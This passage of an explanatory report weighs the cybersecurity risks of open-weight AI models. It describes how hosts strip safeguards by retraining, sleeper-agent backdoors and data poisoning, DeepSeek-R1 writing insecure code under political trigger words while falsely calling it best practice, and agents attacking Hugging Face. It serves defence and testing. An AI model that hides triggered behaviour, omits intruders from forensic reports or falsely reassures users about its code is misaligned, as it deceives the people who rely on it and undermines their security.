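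Stronger training would have slowed unskilled attackers, but probably not for long. NIST (2026) points out in its summary of CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). One skilled person can retrain the model and share the altered copy with everyone else.

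Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion about malicious actors, because it competes with Z.ai and sells vetted access to its own models. In June, while contesting the government's order against Fable 5, Anthropic stressed that an open-weight model could reproduce the demonstration behind the order. In September it stressed the danger of open weights. The two positions are compatible, since the June demonstration involved minor vulnerabilities, but each suited the company at the time. CAISI and the Japanese institute don't sell models, and their findings about the model's ability support Anthropic's, although the range of 64% to 100% comes from Anthropic.

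### Who gains more from published weights

People who favour vetted access want defenders to get each new ability first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By Z.ai's schedule, GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

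That lead is fairly typical. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly puts that model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 higher, reporting that it rivalled the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost.

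A five-month lead helps only if someone uses it to install fixes. In November, maintainers had fixed only a minority of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 could search much of the same software while the flaws were still there. This weakens the case for vetted access as it has worked so far. It also suggests that releasing the weights even earlier would have been worse for that software, because the problem was slow repair, which a few more people looking for flaws wouldn't have solved.

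Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants broad access for every defender. Z.ai similarly says, according to Baptista and Chen, that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models. All three companies have a commercial interest because Hugging Face distributes models, Z.ai makes them and NVIDIA supplies the chips that run them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues more generally that open models keep a handful of companies from controlling the technology.

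The best evidence for open weights from July is that the attack came from a lab's own closed models, while the victim found open weights more useful than the hosted models it tried. But OpenAI was running its agents without the usual safeguards, so the attack shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. It provides little evidence about how many extra attacks public weights would lead to.

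The disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders can use a new model faster. An attacker needs one unpatched flaw in one target and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer. A defender has to write the fix, test it and get every affected organisation to install it. But defenders have the private source code, the full logs and permission to test their systems as hard as they like. Once they install a fix, that attack stops working for every attacker.

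Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, wrote in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the threshold that made people fear Mythos, yet more than a month after its weights were released there was little public evidence of change. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. A run of critical vulnerabilities followed in October, including PHP2Shell (a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP) and others in the software platform GitLab.

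Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which companies must spend heavily to change how they maintain software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability. He still thought others had exaggerated, and quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

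Lambert's best example is a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The exploit was serious and needed no further action from the visitor. But a criminal would still have to put the site online, get people to open it, and profit from the files. Lambert thinks forecasts of disaster tend to leave out these steps. Agents can increasingly do some of them, however, so they may become less of an obstacle.

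A quiet month was weak evidence for Lambert's first claim, because attackers need time to build tools and victims need time to notice a break-in. October is also weak evidence against the claim, because the alarm over the PHP flaws didn't depend on open weights. According to The Next Web, researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models.

The overall figures are ambiguous too. The French site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The count doesn't show which models the attackers used.

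Better evidence would compare how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws with how quickly organisations install the fixes, before and after a strong open-weight model is released. If exploitation speeds up more than patching, attackers are gaining more than defenders. The comparison would have to account for hosted models, which improve over the same period.

Investigators would also have to record which model an attacker used, when they can tell. More of the known cases involve hosted models, partly because providers keep records. Anthropic could report that customers had misused Claude Code, but Z.ai can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. A count of known cases therefore probably understates the role of open weights.

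A security team choosing a backup model has an easier decision than a government or developer considering a new release. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, and attackers will keep their copies whether or not the team downloads one. At most, the team adds slightly to the demand that encourages developers to publish more. The risk of misuse is therefore a poor reason for a hospital to go without the model, though it is a serious reason to be careful about the next release.

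The hardware is also becoming easier to get. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. At 4.5 bits per parameter, it would take up about 180 GB and fit on two of the 128 GB desktop computers described earlier, which a small company or a small criminal group could afford.

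### Planted triggers and poisoned training data

Someone can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular word, date or file name, and then do something else. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. In forensic work, the trigger might be a network address that a state's hackers use, which the model would then leave out of its report. No such backdoor is known in GLM-5.2 or any other leading open-weight model, but a well-made one would be hard to notice.

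Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 how a model could hide harmful behaviour. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

A developer could plant a backdoor, but an outsider could also do it by poisoning the training data, publishing text in the hope that a developer will collect it. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Developers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

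The models in that experiment were far smaller than GLM-5.2, and the trigger only made them produce gibberish. Teaching a model to omit one intruder from an otherwise accurate report is a subtler task and might take many more documents. Still, the result suggests that a vast amount of training text is not enough reason to dismiss the risk of poisoning.

An outsider can also alter a model after its release. Volunteers and companies constantly publish compressed or retrained copies of popular models, and a defender whose hardware is short of memory may choose a compressed copy over the original. Whoever made that copy could have made other changes to the model without disclosing them.

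Having the weights doesn't let a defender rule out a backdoor. A rule such as "omit this address" is spread across many parameters, so it can't be read from any single one. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. If a model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible four-token sequences, and a machine that tried a million a second would need around 16 million years to test them all.

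In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that detects backdoored models by using their tendency to repeat parts of the text that poisoned them. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A clean scan is useful evidence, but it can't prove that a model is safe. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will reveal.

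Hosted models could have the same kinds of flaw, and customers can't scan their weights. But a provider that finds a backdoor in a hosted model can remove it for every customer at once, while owners of downloaded copies have to hear about the problem and replace their files themselves.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known trigger found in a widely used open-weight model probably arose by accident. Researchers at CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, to write code, and added politically sensitive details unrelated to the programming. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 sets of trigger words and run five times with each set, for 30,250 tests. The researchers scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

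Without trigger words, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, according to HEAL Security. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong could make insecure code 50% more likely, which would raise the rate to about 28.5%. If 50% is the largest effect among the 121 sets of words, the typical effect was smaller.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for PayPal payments from instructions that included trigger words. The code had secret values written directly into it, handled users' data insecurely and wasn't even valid PHP. The model's response still included an assurance that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". A hurried engineer who relied on that assurance during a repair could have introduced a new flaw.

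CrowdStrike's researchers doubt that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports their unproven hypothesis that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain words with something negative, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. In comments published by SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike stressed that the words don't produce insecure code every time and that the effect is an average over many answers.

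DeepSeek-R1 is old, and CrowdStrike tested it on writing code rather than reading logs. But the logs of a Tibetan charity or a Uyghur news site would be full of these words, so its staff would have good reason to check a newer Chinese model before trusting it. They could give the model the same tasks with the real names and with neutral ones, then compare the error rates. They would need about 310 answers with each set of names to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 19% to 28.5%.

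### Checks on downloaded weights

No single check covers every way a model can go wrong.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file fingerprints with a second source | A copy that someone altered after release | A flaw in the developer's original |
| Use a file format that holds only data | A malicious program inside the model file | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
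| Block outbound network traffic | Stolen evidence leaving the machine | Misleading findings |
| Run tests with known answers | Frequent errors and refusals | A trigger that the tests don't contain |
| Repeat important work with a second model | One model's omissions | Flaws that both models share |

A fingerprint offers little protection if it comes from the same page as the file, because an intruder who can replace one can replace the other. Hugging Face found no sign that July's agents had altered its public models, but the agents got far enough into its systems to make tampering worth considering. A team can compare its file with a fingerprint on the developer's site, or with one that another organisation recorded earlier. It should also check the small files that format prompts this way, because someone could hide an instruction in them without changing the weights.

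Some older model file formats can run a program as soon as the user opens the file. In PyTorch, a common toolkit for AI models, this risk comes from a storage method called pickle. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the model's numbers and their labels. Some models also come with extra code that the serving software will run if the user allows it. A forensic team should either leave this option off or have someone read the code first.

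A model's weights can't run a command, send a file or open an internet connection without the software around them. Keeping evidence read-only and blocking outbound traffic, the same limits that contain planted instructions, therefore also prevent most of the damage a backdoor could do directly. A compromised model could still write a misleading report, so the remaining two checks are needed.

CrowdStrike warns that generic benchmarks aren't enough and advises companies to test a model in the environment where they will use it. A forensic team can do this by replaying an old attack, as it would to measure refusals, with its own machine names, languages and customers' names in the log. This test may happen to include a trigger that a public benchmark would never contain, though a trigger based on next year's date would still go undetected.

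A second model from an unrelated developer helps less if both models were trained on the same data. Two models that learned from the same poisoned web pages could share a backdoor. Many developers also train new models partly on the answers of existing ones. An ordinary text search of the log can still find a known address that both models left out.

### Rules on Chinese models

American legal restrictions on Chinese models have mostly applied to government work. Private companies have used the models openly. Andrew Ng's team reviewed its software with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI published its work with GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

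The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. The list restricts what others may supply to a company, but it doesn't forbid people to download what the company publishes. A defender who wants to send Z.ai unpublished technical data, perhaps to report a fault in the model, should ask a lawyer first because the restrictions may apply.

Defence work has the strictest rules. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to keep AI from DeepSeek and other companies based in China off its systems. It also restricts contractors' use of such AI in their work for the department, with waivers for purposes such as research and testing. A defence contractor that used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in could therefore breach its contract.

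Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Agencies need to check the wording of such bans, because a ban on an app may not cover weights on an agency's own server, while a ban on a company's products probably does. Renting a Chinese model from an American cloud company avoids sending data to China, but a rule based on who developed the model would still apply.

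Some members of Congress want to go further. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep AI from China and other adversary countries out of federal agencies, with limited exceptions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill in January 2025 to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which could make it illegal to download new weights. Neither bill had passed by the end of 2025. The wider debate about whether developers should keep publishing frontier weights continued in October 2026.

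European rules leave more room for self-hosting. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's own service in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, but that objection mostly does not apply to a copy on a disconnected machine. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the developer. A company that retrains a model can take on some of those duties, but the European Commission's guidance sets the threshold at about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Retraining a large model to refuse less would normally use far less than that.

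Private contracts may be stricter than any of these laws. A bank or hospital may have promised a customer or insurer that it won't use Chinese software, and an exception is much easier to negotiate before an attack.

### American and European alternatives

An organisation that can't use a Chinese model may give up less than it expects, at least for repair. On CWE-bench, the repair test with planted flaws, Large 4 from the French company Mistral scored slightly above GLM 5.3 but well below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

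The evidence on investigation is older and less encouraging. On SIABench, even Meta's best Llama 3.1 model scored less than half as high as DeepSeek-Reasoner, and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is built on the weakest Llama 3.1 model. Switching to an American model doesn't eliminate refusals either, since Llama-3.3-70B refused requests from the student defenders.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80 GB GPU, and OpenAI reported that it came close to the hosted o4-mini model on reasoning tests. Self-hosting removes most of the conflict of interest in using an OpenAI model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. The model's age is a bigger drawback, because it came out almost a year before the July attack.

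The American institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so outsiders can search it for planted documents. This is an unusual advantage for an organisation that worries most about poisoned data. The OLMo models are smaller and less capable than the leading Chinese ones, which probably limits them to narrow jobs such as finding passwords in a log or checking another model's list of addresses.

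Open-weight models of any origin still trailed the best hosted ones in October 2026, when closed models held the top eight places on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. A defence contractor might therefore do best to use vetted access to a hosted model for most of the work and run Mistral Large 4 on its own machines for requests that fail on the hosted model. Before relying on them, it should replay an old attack through both models and any newer American open-weight model its contracts allow.
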